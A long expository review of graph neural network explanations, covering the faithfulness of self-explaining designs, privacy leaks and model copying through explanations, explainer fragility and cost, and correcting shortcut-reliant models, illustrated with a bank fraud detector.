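High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good explanation. GSAT classified every coloured graph correctly, yet EST rejected 59% of its explanations. In one run, GSAT typically selected a single red node for class 0 and a single blue node for class 1. These are the right colours, but one blue node can't show that blue is in the majority. In one run, DIR selected the violet node for class 0, much as in the invented example. The theorem does not cover DIR, because DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead of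 penalising each one selected, but with a share of 1% it evidently learned a similar code.

The contrast is sharpest on the digits. GSAT selected the digit along with some of the background, and its scores ranked the digit's nodes well above the others, with a ROC-AUC of 82.5, where 50 is chance. EST rejected only 2.4% of GSAT's explanations. SMGNN was 87% accurate but mostly highlighted background, with a ROC-AUC of 43, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations.

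That contrast is weaker evidence about the two designs than it seems, because GSAT used its usual settings on the digits, while SMGNN's penalties were 100 times stronger than usual on both the digits and the molecules. SMGNN's scores on those datasets were also so small that the researchers had to rescale them before choosing which nodes to count as the explanation. The highlighted background nodes may therefore just have the largest of many tiny scores, all of which still reach the classifier. On the tweets, where SMGNN kept its usual settings, it picked out emotional words, and EST rejected only 4% of its explanations.

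GSAT's perfect result on the tweets, by contrast, looks better than it is. GSAT gave almost every word a score near 1, so its explanation was nearly the whole tweet.

The fault also depends on the task. A short explanation can include everything the network uses when the evidence is compact, like a digit or a few emotional words. When the answer depends on a majority among 95 nodes, a network trained to give a short explanation has to leave out something it uses.

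### When explanations contain too much

If the penalty on explanation size is too weak, self-explaining GNNs trained with different random seeds can give different explanations. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace this inconsistency to redundancy, meaning parts of an explanation that do not help account for the decision. A weak penalty lets the extractor include irrelevant edges, and each training run can include different ones.

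Accuracy is a poor guide to the right penalty. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that choosing settings by validation accuracy is one reason penalties end up too weak. When they varied SMGNN's penalty on a synthetic dataset, accuracy stayed at about 95% to 97% over a wide range of weak penalties, then fell to 93% at a strength of 0.5 and 81% at 1. Near the top of that range, the previously stable scores of the important edges began to depend heavily on surrounding edges.

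Many measures of necessity fail to detect when an explanation is padded with edges that don't matter. If two edges matter, robust Fid+ is equally likely to delete at least one of them whether the explanation has five edges or 20. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If that number is three, the chance of deleting at least one that matters is 90% with five edges but 28% with 20, so padding lowers the score. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their measure fell from 54 to 34 out of 100, while robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21. A bank could use their measure alongside EST, which detects omissions but not padding.

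Tai, Zhong and colleagues conclude that redundancy is hard to eliminate, but that combining the explanations of several networks reduces the harm. With five networks, this adds about 400% to the computing cost. Tai, Liu and colleagues propose a much cheaper method that needs only one. They feed the network its own explanation, record how much each edge's score changes, and reduce the scores of the unstable edges:

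new score = max( 0, (1 − η · change) × old score )

With η = 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on the second pass gets a final score of 0.54. An edge that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 gets 0.78 and now ranks above the first. Across four self-explaining designs and four datasets, this adjustment improved the ranking of the known correct edges in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points of ROC-AUC, and increased computation by only 4% to 6%.

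A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. If the coloured-node network receives only the green node, it finds no red or blue nodes and selects the green node again. The explanation is stable, but it omits the network's check for red and blue nodes.

In a self-explaining GNN, the corrected scores are also the classifier's input, so using them can change predictions. Tai, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy usually changed little. They also briefly retrained the classifier on the corrected scores. This raised accuracy by as much as 8 points, so it must have changed some predictions. Another remedy, from Tai, Zhong and colleagues' *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026), changes more of the network by continuing to train both the extractor and the classifier, with a loss that penalises differences between the two passes.

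### Designs that keep information out of the classifier

Even when the extractor selects a sensible subgraph, information from the rest of the graph can reach the classifier by other routes. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues identify four design choices that restrict these routes:

- The classifier starts from the nodes' original features, not from the extractor's representations, which already contain information about their neighbours.
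- Irrelevant parts get a score of exactly zero, so that none of their messages get through.
- The final summary of the graph covers only the explanation.
- Messages travel only between neighbours, with no shortcuts that connect distant nodes.

None of the six designs examined reliably satisfied all four conditions, so the researchers added the missing conditions. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines sufficiency and necessity.

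Restricting the final summary was the safest change. On the datasets where a compact explanation made sense, it improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. Using exact zeros was riskier. It made RAGE, a self-explaining GNN, slightly more accurate, and more faithful on all four of its datasets. But it cut GSAT's accuracy on a synthetic dataset from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24, probably because gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros.

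Combining changes produced equally mixed results. LECI is a network designed to keep working when its data change. On coloured digits, three of the changes together raised its accuracy from 26% to 75% and its faithfulness from 48 to 61. On a dataset of drug-like molecules, the same three lowered its accuracy from 71% to 59% and its faithfulness from 43 to 21. An ordinary GNN does about as well as LECI on those molecules, and the extractors tend to give every part of the graph almost the same score. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues take this as a sign that focusing on a small subgraph may offer no advantage there.

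These scores also depend on which alterations the measure allows. On one dataset, GSAT ranked second to LECI in sufficiency when the measure could swap in surroundings from other graphs, but first when it could only delete edges. Readers can therefore interpret a bank's published faithfulness score only if the bank also reports how it altered the graphs.

Keeping the rest of the graph out of the classifier can't solve the problem alone. If deleting an unrelated payment makes the extractor select a different subgraph, the prediction can still change, even when the classifier uses only that subgraph. In the coloured-node example, the classifier receives only a single node, so all the hidden information is in the extractor's choice of node.

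### The case for self-explaining networks

Despite these faults, there is a good argument for building explanations into the network. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that for an ordinary GNN powerful enough to give different inputs different representations, the only perfectly faithful explanation is everything that can influence the prediction. For a two-layer fraud model, that means every account within two steps of the flagged one, whatever the weights are, which is too broad to be useful. A post-hoc explainer must give up some faithfulness to offer a shorter explanation, while a self-explaining GNN can in principle be both perfectly faithful and informative.

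Some self-explaining networks come close to reporting what they use when the evidence is compact. In tests by Tai and colleagues on four standard benchmarks, GSAT ranked the known correct edges with a ROC-AUC between 91 and 99, and its accuracy was between 91% and 100%. SMGNN's ROC-AUC ranged from 84 to 99, and its Fid− was about 2% or less on all four. These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained networks whose explanations matched the digit in an image almost perfectly, yet swapping the colours of two corner patches cut accuracy from nearly 100% to below 4%. Their Fid− results on the coloured graphs show that a low Fid− doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either.

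A post-hoc explainer can be just as wrong about a model, but it isn't part of the model, so the bank can discard its explanation and try another method. The bank can also apply a post-hoc method to a self-explaining network by treating the extractor and classifier as one function. EST does essentially this, which is how it can reveal that red and blue nodes matter. But revealing this doesn't fix the network, because the network uses the misleading explanation to make its predictions.

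Suppose someone deletes the green and violet nodes from the data because they are irrelevant to the task. A plain GNN that had learned to compare red with blue would make the same predictions as before. The self-explaining network would return 0.5 for every graph, because training made it depend on those two nodes.

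## What does an explainer expose or cost when the deployed model stays fixed?

A deployed GNN that returns explanations gives out more information than one that returns only labels, even if its predictions stay the same. Outsiders can use this information to build a closer copy of the model or to work out which nodes in a private graph are connected. Explanations can also change when the predictions don't, and they can take hundreds of times as much computation as the predictions.

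If a payment between two other accounts helped to flag a customer, a faithful explanation would reveal that payment. Olatunji and Funke (2022) point out in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* that explanations made of nodes or edges let a recipient trivially reconstruct large parts of a neighbourhood. A bank that sends GNNExplainer's edge masks to customers therefore discloses parts of its payment graph.

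### Copying the model

In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help an outsider imitate a GNN that a company offers only as an online service. The outsider never sees the weights or the architecture, but for each molecule submitted, the service returns a prediction and an importance score for every atom. The team's method, EGSteal, trains a copy to match both the predictions and the scores.

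The table compares EGSteal with the best of four methods that use predictions alone. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) measures how similarly the copy and the original model rank the atoms by importance, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings.

| Molecules | Disagreement rate, predictions alone | Disagreement rate, EGSteal | Rank correlation, predictions alone | Rank correlation, EGSteal |
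|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 19.6% | 12.2% | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| NCI109 | 23.3% | 14.0% | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| AIDS | 11.8% | 6.8% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Mutagenicity | 15.0% | 11.2% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| BACE | 39.2% | 35.1% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tox21 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| HIV | 2.4% | 4.5% | 0.16 | 0.37 |

On five of the seven datasets, the explanations reduced disagreement by about 4 to 9 percentage points. The rank correlations rose on all seven, but this is less surprising because EGSteal trains on the original model's rankings and the other methods do not.

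The two exceptions probably favour the older methods less than they appear to. Positive cases are rare in both datasets, so a copy that always predicts "negative" would match the original most of the time. On HIV, the method with the lowest disagreement had the same rate in every run, which is what such a copy would produce. That method's ROC-AUC was 60, compared with 66 for EGSteal and 79 for the original.

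How much an explanation reveals about a model depends on the explainer. On NCI109, Ma and colleagues compared EGSteal, which also uses explanations, with a basic copying method that uses only predictions. Explanations from Graph-CAM, which scores atoms using the classifier's weights, raised the copy's agreement with the original model by 11.6 points, compared with 3.6 for PGExplainer and 3.4 for GNNExplainer. The main results all use Graph-CAM, which the copy also uses to compute its own explanations, so they are close to the worst case.

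The outsider also needs suitable data. In the main tests, the submitted molecules came from the same dataset as the original model's training data. When the original had trained on NCI109 and the outsider had only AIDS molecules, the rank correlation was 0.07.

A drug company loses intellectual property if someone makes a close copy of its model. A fraudster with a close copy of a bank's model could try out payment patterns on it without the bank noticing.

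### Recovering private connections

An explanation can reveal edges without naming any. Many explainers rate a node's features, reporting, for example, that an account's total turnover mattered and its age did not. Olatunji and Funke describe a company whose product department holds data on users' behaviour (the node features), while its marketing department holds the record of who interacts with whom (the edges). Privacy law stops marketing from sharing that record, so marketing trains a GNN and gives the product department only predictions and feature explanations.

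Even when the model stays fixed, its explanations can reveal which nodes in the graph are connected. In many graphs, connected nodes tend to have the same label, and a GNN mixes each node's information with its neighbours'. The features that matter for one node therefore tend to matter for its neighbours too, so similar explanations for two nodes suggest an edge between them. Olatunji and Funke found that gradient explanations revealed the most about the graph, although they were the least faithful to the model. A company that releases such explanations could therefore expose its users' connections while giving them little insight into the model.

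Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra (2025), in *ReconXF*, examined a case where the company has taken precautions. It publishes exact feature explanations, but it releases the features and labels only after adding noise that satisfies differential privacy. This is a guarantee that one person's data can barely affect what is released. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, the release method M must satisfy

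Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra used an extremely strict ε = 0.01. At that setting, the standard way of adding noise to a yes-or-no label keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 50.25%, so the released label is almost random.

The next table gives the ROC-AUC for recovering edges, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GraphLIME is a surrogate method that rates features by fitting a simpler model to a node's neighbourhood.

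| Graph | No explanations | Gradient explanations | GraphLIME explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| PubMed (citations) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Bitcoin-α (trust between users) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Citations among 169,343 papers | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The noise reduced recovery to roughly the level of guessing when no explanations were available, but it gave almost no protection on Cora and CiteSeer when exact gradient explanations were. ReconXF also handles noise better than the baseline, but this explains little of the gap on Cora, where an older method that only adds the explanations to the baseline scored 0.91.

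The leak was small on the last two graphs. Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra attribute this to those graphs having few features relative to their structure. Bitcoin-α has 8 features per node and Cora has 1,433, so explanations on Bitcoin-α contain much less detail to compare. If a bank's fraud model uses only a few account totals, its explanations may also leak little.

A score of 0.94 doesn't mean an outsider can reconstruct the whole graph. Random guessing had an average precision of about 0.5 in these tests, which suggests they contained as many unconnected pairs as real edges. In the full Cora graph, unconnected pairs outnumber edges by more than 600 to 1. A method that found 90% of the edges but also wrongly flagged 10% of the unconnected pairs would return about 4,900 real edges and 366,000 false ones. The leak is more serious when someone already suspects that two particular people are connected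 and wants to check.

### Adding noise to the explanations

Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026) show in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* that the natural fix, adding noise to the explanations, is not enough at the usual noise levels. At ε = 5, within the range of 1 to 8 they describe as typical, their reconstruction method, PRIVX, reached a ROC-AUC above 0.7 on five of seven graphs.

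They also compared explainers, and argued that the result depends on homophily, the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. On graphs with high homophily, they expect explainers that draw on a whole neighbourhood, such as GNNExplainer and GraphLIME, to leak more than gradients do. Combining information from many neighbours produces a stronger signal, which survives the noise better. When most edges join nodes with different labels, they expect the order to narrow or reverse. Their results at ε = 5 support this only in part:

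| Graph | Homophily | GCN, gradients | GCN, GNNExplainer | GraphSAGE, gradients | GraphSAGE, GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Citations among 169,343 papers | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Amazon ratings | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Chameleon (web pages) | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
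| IMDB (films) | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

For GCNs, the pattern held on the three small citation graphs and reversed on IMDB. With GraphSAGE, GNNExplainer leaked clearly more than gradients on Cora, as the rule predicts, but also on Chameleon, which contradicts it. The two explainers leaked about equally on the other five graphs. GraphLIME also leaked less than gradients for the GCN on CiteSeer (0.67 against 0.80), although the paper's text reports that neighbourhood explainers leaked more on every high-homophily dataset. A bank would do better to test its own graph and model than to choose an explainer by homophily alone.

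The advice also depends on whether the company adds noise to the explanations before releasing them. Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra assume it does, and recommend gradient explanations for high-homophily graphs. If the company releases exact explanations, the ReconXF results suggest the opposite, since gradients exposed almost all of Cora's edges and GraphLIME exposed few.

PRIVX is limited evidence about real attackers, first because it learns from example neighbourhoods whose edges are known, which an outsider may not have. Second, it often did just as well when it received noisy features instead of noisy explanations, scoring 0.83 to 0.85 on Cora and 0.91 on CiteSeer. Someone who already holds lightly protected features may therefore learn little more from the explanations. In the paper's setting, however, the company releases only the explanations, so they are the main source of the leak.

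### The same prediction with a different explanation

A fixed model can also give two nearly identical graphs the same label while the explainer produces quite different explanations for them. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, searched for small changes to a graph that would cause this. The changes had to preserve the correct prediction, remove none of the edges in the original explanation and leave the graph's overall structure almost the same. Changing two edges in the graph could change 70% of the edges in the explanation.

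In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) measured how much changing a graph's edges worsens explanations. They used synthetic graphs with known correct explanations and scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. On a graph of about 300 nodes, changing five or six edges per target lowered PGExplainer's score from 0.64 to 0.38, while only 0.2% of predicted labels changed. The researchers chose the changes to mislead PGExplainer, but GNNExplainer's score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.40.

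These figures describe a worst case, because the researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the explainer. Fifteen random changes to the same graph left PGExplainer's score at 0.64. A bank that tested its explainer only with random changes would wrongly conclude that nobody could manipulate it.

Cosine similarity, a common measure of stability, would not reveal the problem either. The similarity between the edge scores before and after the deliberate changes was 0.975, which looks very stable. It was lower, at 0.945, after the random changes, even though they did no harm.

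But a changed explanation isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose the account in the toy fraud detector gains a neighbour with value 4, which raises the account's probability from 0.82 to 0.97. The account was already flagged, so its label stays the same, but an explanation that names the new neighbour is correct because the model uses it. Something similar may have happened in the experiments. On the 300-node graph, the deliberate changes moved the predicted probability by an average of 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the random ones, so the model was responding to the new edges.

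An explainer may harm the people named in its explanations even when the model stays fixed. Li, Pang and colleagues give the example of a malicious social-media user who gains connections to ordinary users. The model still flags the right person, but the explainer may attribute the flag to the new connections, and the platform may then flag the ordinary users as well. At a bank, an analyst who investigates the counterparties in an explanation could pursue people whose only link to the fraudster is a recent payment. A customer who disputes a flag might also get different reasons on different days, even though the model and the outcome are the same.

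Explanations also differ between models that behave alike. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to distinguish random graphs in which most nodes have a similar number of neighbours from those in which a few hubs have very many. Each node had four features, including its number of neighbours, which in theory should matter most.

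Every network classified the graphs perfectly, but GNNExplainer's ratings of the features varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the representations and the random seed. The number of neighbours was often not the top-rated feature. The ratings for the GIN varied most from graph to graph. Only one feature, how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, received consistently low ratings.

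Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that users should treat these ratings with caution. Their experiment can't show how much of the variation comes from GNNExplainer, because each network was trained separately and may have used different features. Three of the four features depend closely on how many neighbours a node has, so several could be enough for a perfect score. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one fixed network, with different starting masks, would isolate the explainer's instability.

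### What each explanation costs to compute

Each step of GNNExplainer's optimisation runs the model forwards and backwards over the account's neighbourhood, so for large neighbourhoods the time for each explanation is roughly

time ≈ steps × edges × time per edge per step

PGExplainer pays most of its cost once, in training. To see what this means for a bank, assume the following:

- The account's neighbourhood has 10,000 edges, and one forward pass over it takes 2 milliseconds.
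- A backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.
- GNNExplainer runs its default 100 steps.
- PGExplainer's scoring network takes as long as one forward pass of the GNN.

A prediction then takes 2 milliseconds. GNNExplainer needs one forward pass to find the label and 100 steps of 6 milliseconds each, so an explanation takes 0.602 seconds. Once trained, PGExplainer takes 4 milliseconds per explanation. If the bank trains it on 1,000 accounts, going through them 30 times at 12 milliseconds per account, training takes 6 minutes. Including training, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer after about 600 explanations.

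| Task | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer, after training |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged account | 0.6 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 5,000 flagged accounts | 50 minutes | 20 seconds |
| All 1 million accounts | 7 days | 67 minutes |

On these assumptions, one GNNExplainer explanation uses as much computing as 301 predictions. If the bank flags 5,000 of its million accounts, explaining those flags takes longer than scoring all million accounts one by one.

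The slowest cases also take much longer than the average. A large retailer's account might have 2 million edges within two steps, and explaining it would take about 2 minutes. A bank that must approve a card payment in a fraction of a second would have to explain its decision afterward.

### Protections and their price

The simplest protection is to limit who receives which explanation. A bank can give full explanations to its analysts and auditors, and tell customers only about their own transactions. But if a payment between two other accounts decided the case, the customer's explanation will omit it.

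Limiting the number of queries makes copying harder, but less so when each answer includes an explanation. Ma and colleagues found that EGSteal's advantage over the basic method was greatest when it could make few queries. Publishing only the order of the importance scores wouldn't help against EGSteal, which uses only the order. The paper does not test any defences.

Noise protects connections only when there is a lot of it. Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra put the threshold for meaningful protection at ε of 0.5 or less, and say that noise this strong destroys the explanation's usefulness. Their formula for Gaussian noise shows why:

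σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Δ is the most one record can change the explanation, and δ is a small allowed chance of failure, which they set to 0.00001. Suppose importance scores run from 0 to 1 and Δ is 1. Then σ is 0.97 at ε = 5 and 9.7 at ε = 0.5. If one feature's true score is 0.9 and another's is 0.1, the released scores put them in the right order 72% of the time at ε = 5 and 52% at ε = 0.5.

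This kind of noise hurts the customer more than the attacker, because the customer has only one explanation and can't average out the errors, while an attacker can look for patterns across thousands of noisy explanations. At ε = 5, the customer already gets a poor explanation, and the attacker can still recover many edges.

Olatunji and Funke report a better trade-off between protection and usefulness for explanations that only mark each feature as important or not. Their defence randomly flips some of the marks, which reduced their attacks to guessing with a small loss of usefulness. But unlike PRIVX, those attacks did not account for the noise, so the protection may be weaker against a newer method. Random flips can also hide the important features among false ones when an explanation is short. If 10 of Cora's 1,433 features are important and the defence flips each mark with a probability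 of 10%, the explanation will mark about 9 features as important correctly and 142 incorrectly.

Protecting against unstable explanations mainly takes extra computing time. A bank can run GNNExplainer five times with different starting masks and keep only the edges that appear every time, which takes 3 seconds per account instead of 0.6. This removes edges that one run picked by chance, but not edges that someone added on purpose, which are in the graph on every run. To catch those, the bank could also explain the account as it stood a week earlier and have an analyst check any counterparty who appears only in the newer explanation.

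## When do explanations lead to a deployed model being replaced, corrected or retrained?

An explanation leads to a new model only when people act on it. An analyst may notice that a fraud detector relies on the wrong evidence and have the detector corrected. Customers may learn which payments counted against them and stop making those payments, which changes the data used for retraining. Or a bank may replace its detector because it wants a model that produces its own explanations.

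### Attach, replace or correct

Suppose a bank already uses a plain GNN to flag accounts, and an auditor asks for reasons. The bank's options differ in how much they change:

| Choice | What changes | What the bank should test again |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a post-hoc explainer | The information the service gives out | Model state and predictions before and after, faithfulness, leaks |
| Replace the model with a self-explaining one | Architecture, weights and probably some decisions | Everything it would test in a new model, including the flagging threshold |
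| Correct the model | Some weights or an added layer, and the features it uses | Accuracy with and without the shortcut, changed decisions, other shortcuts |

Attaching an explainer is the easiest choice to undo. Ying and colleagues suggest using GNNExplainer to debug models and find systematic mistakes, so attaching one is a sensible first step even for a bank that expects to do more later.

A replacement can't inherit the old model's test results. In their survey of trustworthy GNNs, Zhang and colleagues treat robustness to attack, privacy and fairness as requirements separate from accuracy, and give the example of a credit-scoring GNN that declines loans because of gender, race or age. The bank would have to repeat its tests for all of these. It could also run both models on the same accounts for a few weeks, with the old one still making the decisions, to see which customers the switch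 would affect. (Equally accurate models can disagree on many accounts.)

Replacing the detector is a poor remedy for a shortcut, because the new model would learn from the same data. If a single night-time payment is enough to identify each fraudulent account, GSAT's loss even favours keeping that payment over a loop of two payments, which incurs a larger penalty. The new model's explanations might make the shortcut easier to spot, but someone would still have to remove it.

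### Finding a shortcut and confirming it

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a detailed procedure for correcting "Clever Hans" image classifiers, which get the right answers from the wrong evidence. They are named after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its examiner's body language.

To find such evidence, Anders and colleagues compute a heat map of the important pixels for each image in a class, group similar heat maps, and inspect the most distinct groups. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. A person still has to judge each group. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups were good examples, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, revealed a doubtful clue.

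Searching for unusual data without using explanations can miss these clues. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the airplane pictures in another dataset and trained a network on it. A method that looks for outliers in the network's internal representations did barely better than chance at finding the marked pictures. The same method worked perfectly when the patch was on pictures of other things that they had deliberately mislabelled as airplanes.

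GNN tools for this kind of search also exist. *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents SliceGXQ, which lets users find the nodes and layers responsible for wrong predictions, fine-tune layers, and compare the model's behaviour before and after. But a bank that examined only wrong predictions could easily miss a shortcut, because the shortcut mostly produces correct predictions on the bank's existing data. The bank should explain a sample of correct predictions too.

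An explanation only suggests a shortcut, so the next step is to confirm it by intervention. Anders and colleagues add the suspected clue to samples that lack it and measure how much the output moves:

S = average over clean samples of | f(sample with the clue added) − f(sample) |

The earlier fraud model uses the score z = 0.6x₁ + 1.2x₂, where x₁ marks a loop of payments and x₂ is night-time activity. An honest account with no night-time activity has a fraud probability of 0.05. Adding the activity raises the probability to 0.86, so S is 0.81 and the model does use night-time activity as a shortcut.

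The test is necessary because a model does not always use a clue that is present in the data. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit for each network. All were about 98% to 99% accurate on uncoloured digits. When the researchers coloured every test image, accuracy fell below 30% for at least five of the networks, but those trained with coloured 2s or 4s seemed to have barely learned to use the colour. The search through heat maps also did not reveal the problem with the 8s, although the network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s.

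Interventions need more care on graphs. Adding a night-time payment to an account also adds an edge and raises the account's turnover, so the prediction may change for those reasons. Changing the time of an existing payment is a cleaner test of whether timing affects the prediction.

### Editing the model or retraining it

The quickest correction hides the clue from the model. Anders and colleagues represent the clue as a direction v, a list of numbers with length 1, in the input or in one of the network's layers. They then insert a step that fixes every sample's position along v:

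x′ = x − (v·x)v + (v·r)v

Here r is the average clean sample, so the outputs for clean samples should stay roughly the same. In the fraud model, v is the night-time input, and clean accounts have x₂ = −2. The edited model therefore sets x₂ to −2 for every account, so its score becomes 0.6x₁ − 2.4.

The predicted fraud probability stays at 0.05 for honest accounts but falls from 0.95 to 0.14 for fraudulent ones. The model still ranks every fraudulent account above every honest one, but at the bank's threshold of 0.7 it would flag no fraudulent accounts. The original weights are unchanged, so comparing them before and after would not reveal the edit. As Anders and colleagues point out, this method suppresses the clue without letting the network adapt. The bank would need to lower its threshold or retrain the model.

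Their other method adds the clue to samples of every class, so that the clue no longer predicts the label, and then continues training. Suppose the bank alters copies of its data so that half the accounts in each class have night-time activity. At the current weights, the gradient of the ordinary task loss is about −0.45 for w₁, the weight on the loop, and 0.81 for w₂, the weight on night-time activity. The next step therefore raises w₁ and lowers w₂, which eventually settles at zero. The method needs no explanation-guided loss, because night-time activity doesn't help predict the label in the altered data.

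The extra training worked almost completely on the coloured digits, leaving every network about as accurate on fully coloured test images as on ordinary ones. The results on ImageNet were more mixed. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the data and compared it with a control fine-tuned the same way on unmodified pictures. When they added a jigsaw pattern to every test picture, the control's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected model's was about 50%. The garbage-truck watermark had little effect on either model, so the two performed about equally.

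The correction worked best when the researchers added simple clues at the input and complex ones, such as mannequin heads, at a deeper layer of the network.

### Checking the corrected model

A successful correction can lower the accuracy a bank measures, because the bank's old test data also contain the shortcut. Anders and colleagues therefore test each model on the original data and on data where every sample contains the shortcut.

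The test of a corrected model should use the real clue, not the estimate that guided the correction. In the experiments inside the network, Anders and colleagues represented each clue by a learned direction and used that direction both to correct the model and to test it. The corrected models did far better than the controls on all four clues. But heat maps showed that the model corrected for a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas still relied on parts of it. The learned direction had probably not captured the pattern properly, so the model passed a test that had the same flaw as the correction.

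The bank should also repeat the search, since a network that loses one shortcut may start relying on another. A search that finds nothing is only weakly reassuring. Anders and colleagues ranked ImageNet's classes by how distinct their groups of heat maps were, and found doubtful clues even among the 20 lowest-ranked classes.

### The evidence from graphs

Younesian and colleagues give the closest GNN equivalent with published numbers. Their method, XIGL, works in rounds:

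1. Train a GNN on a few graphs with known relevant nodes, using an explanation-guided loss.
2. Explain its predictions on the remaining graphs.
3. Choose a batch of graphs and ask an expert which nodes should matter.
4. Add the answers to the annotated set and fine-tune the GNN on it.
5. Repeat until the annotation budget runs out.

They annotated five coloured graphs per round for 20 rounds, and 50 digit graphs per round for ten rounds. The table compares choosing graphs to annotate at random with choosing those whose explanations concentrate on the fewest nodes. It gives per cent accuracy on test graphs without a usable shortcut.

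| Network | Coloured graphs, random | Coloured graphs, concentrated explanations | Digits, random | Digits, concentrated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58 | 64 | 27 | 29 |
| GIN | 69 | 67 | 33 | 28 |
| GraphSAGE | 60 | 56 | 26 | 28 |
| GAT | 53 | 50 | 27 | 29 |

Explanations helped choose graphs for three of the four networks on the digits but for only one on the coloured graphs. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 23 points on the coloured graphs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that explanations direct experts to the right graphs better than chance.

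The study by Younesian and colleagues provides limited evidence about correcting deployed models. Its GNN trains with the explanation-guided loss from the first round, so nobody corrects a finished model that already relies on a shortcut. The "expert" answers come from the design of the datasets, and the study leaves real-world data for future work. No published case appears to give before-and-after figures for a GNN in everyday use that its owner corrected because of an explanation. The image results remain better evidence that such a correction can work.

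### When people act on the explanations

Explanations can also change a model through the people who receive them. Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to get a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had saved 10% of your income instead of 8%". If many applicants follow such advice, the bank's data changes, and so does the next model trained on that data.

Suppose a lender sets its threshold halfway between the average savings rates of accepted and rejected applicants. If these are 14% and 6%, the threshold is 10%. A random group of rejected applicants, equal in number to the accepted ones, then raises its savings rate to exactly 10%. If the lender counts them as good borrowers, the average for accepted applicants falls to 12% and the new threshold is 9%. If a second group of the same size then raises its rate to 9%, the threshold falls to 8.5%. People who save 9%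 now get loans without any advice, and the lender may be taking on riskier borrowers.

Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated this process on tabular data, with several methods of generating advice. In each of 50 rounds, they gave advice to 5% of the people in the unfavourable class, assumed that everyone followed it, and continued training the model on the new data. By the end, most of the people who started in that class had received advice.

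On a synthetic dataset with overlapping classes, the final models disagreed with the original ones on up to nearly 25% of people. Their F-scores on untouched test data also fell by about 5 to 10 points, even with the gentlest methods. The F-score combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On real data, the largest average drop was more than 10 points, on a set of credit-card defaults. When the synthetic classes were easy to separate, performance barely changed.

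The 25% figure compares the last model with the first, so it includes any changes that 50 rounds of retraining would have caused without recourse. The simulation also assumes that everyone who follows the advice truly belongs in the favourable class. A bank that waited to see who repaid would have better labels, and its model should drift less. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about people's behaviour may be too simple.

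They also tested ways to limit the drift, such as advising people to go well past the threshold or to become more like the average accepted applicant. These reduced the drift on synthetic data, but the benefits were less clear on real data, and the person receiving the advice has to do more. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models advice that can change the true outcome as well as the prediction, for example when saving more makes someone a more reliable borrower. It gives conditions under which a lender can find a stable policy, but assumes the lender knows how each change affects the others.

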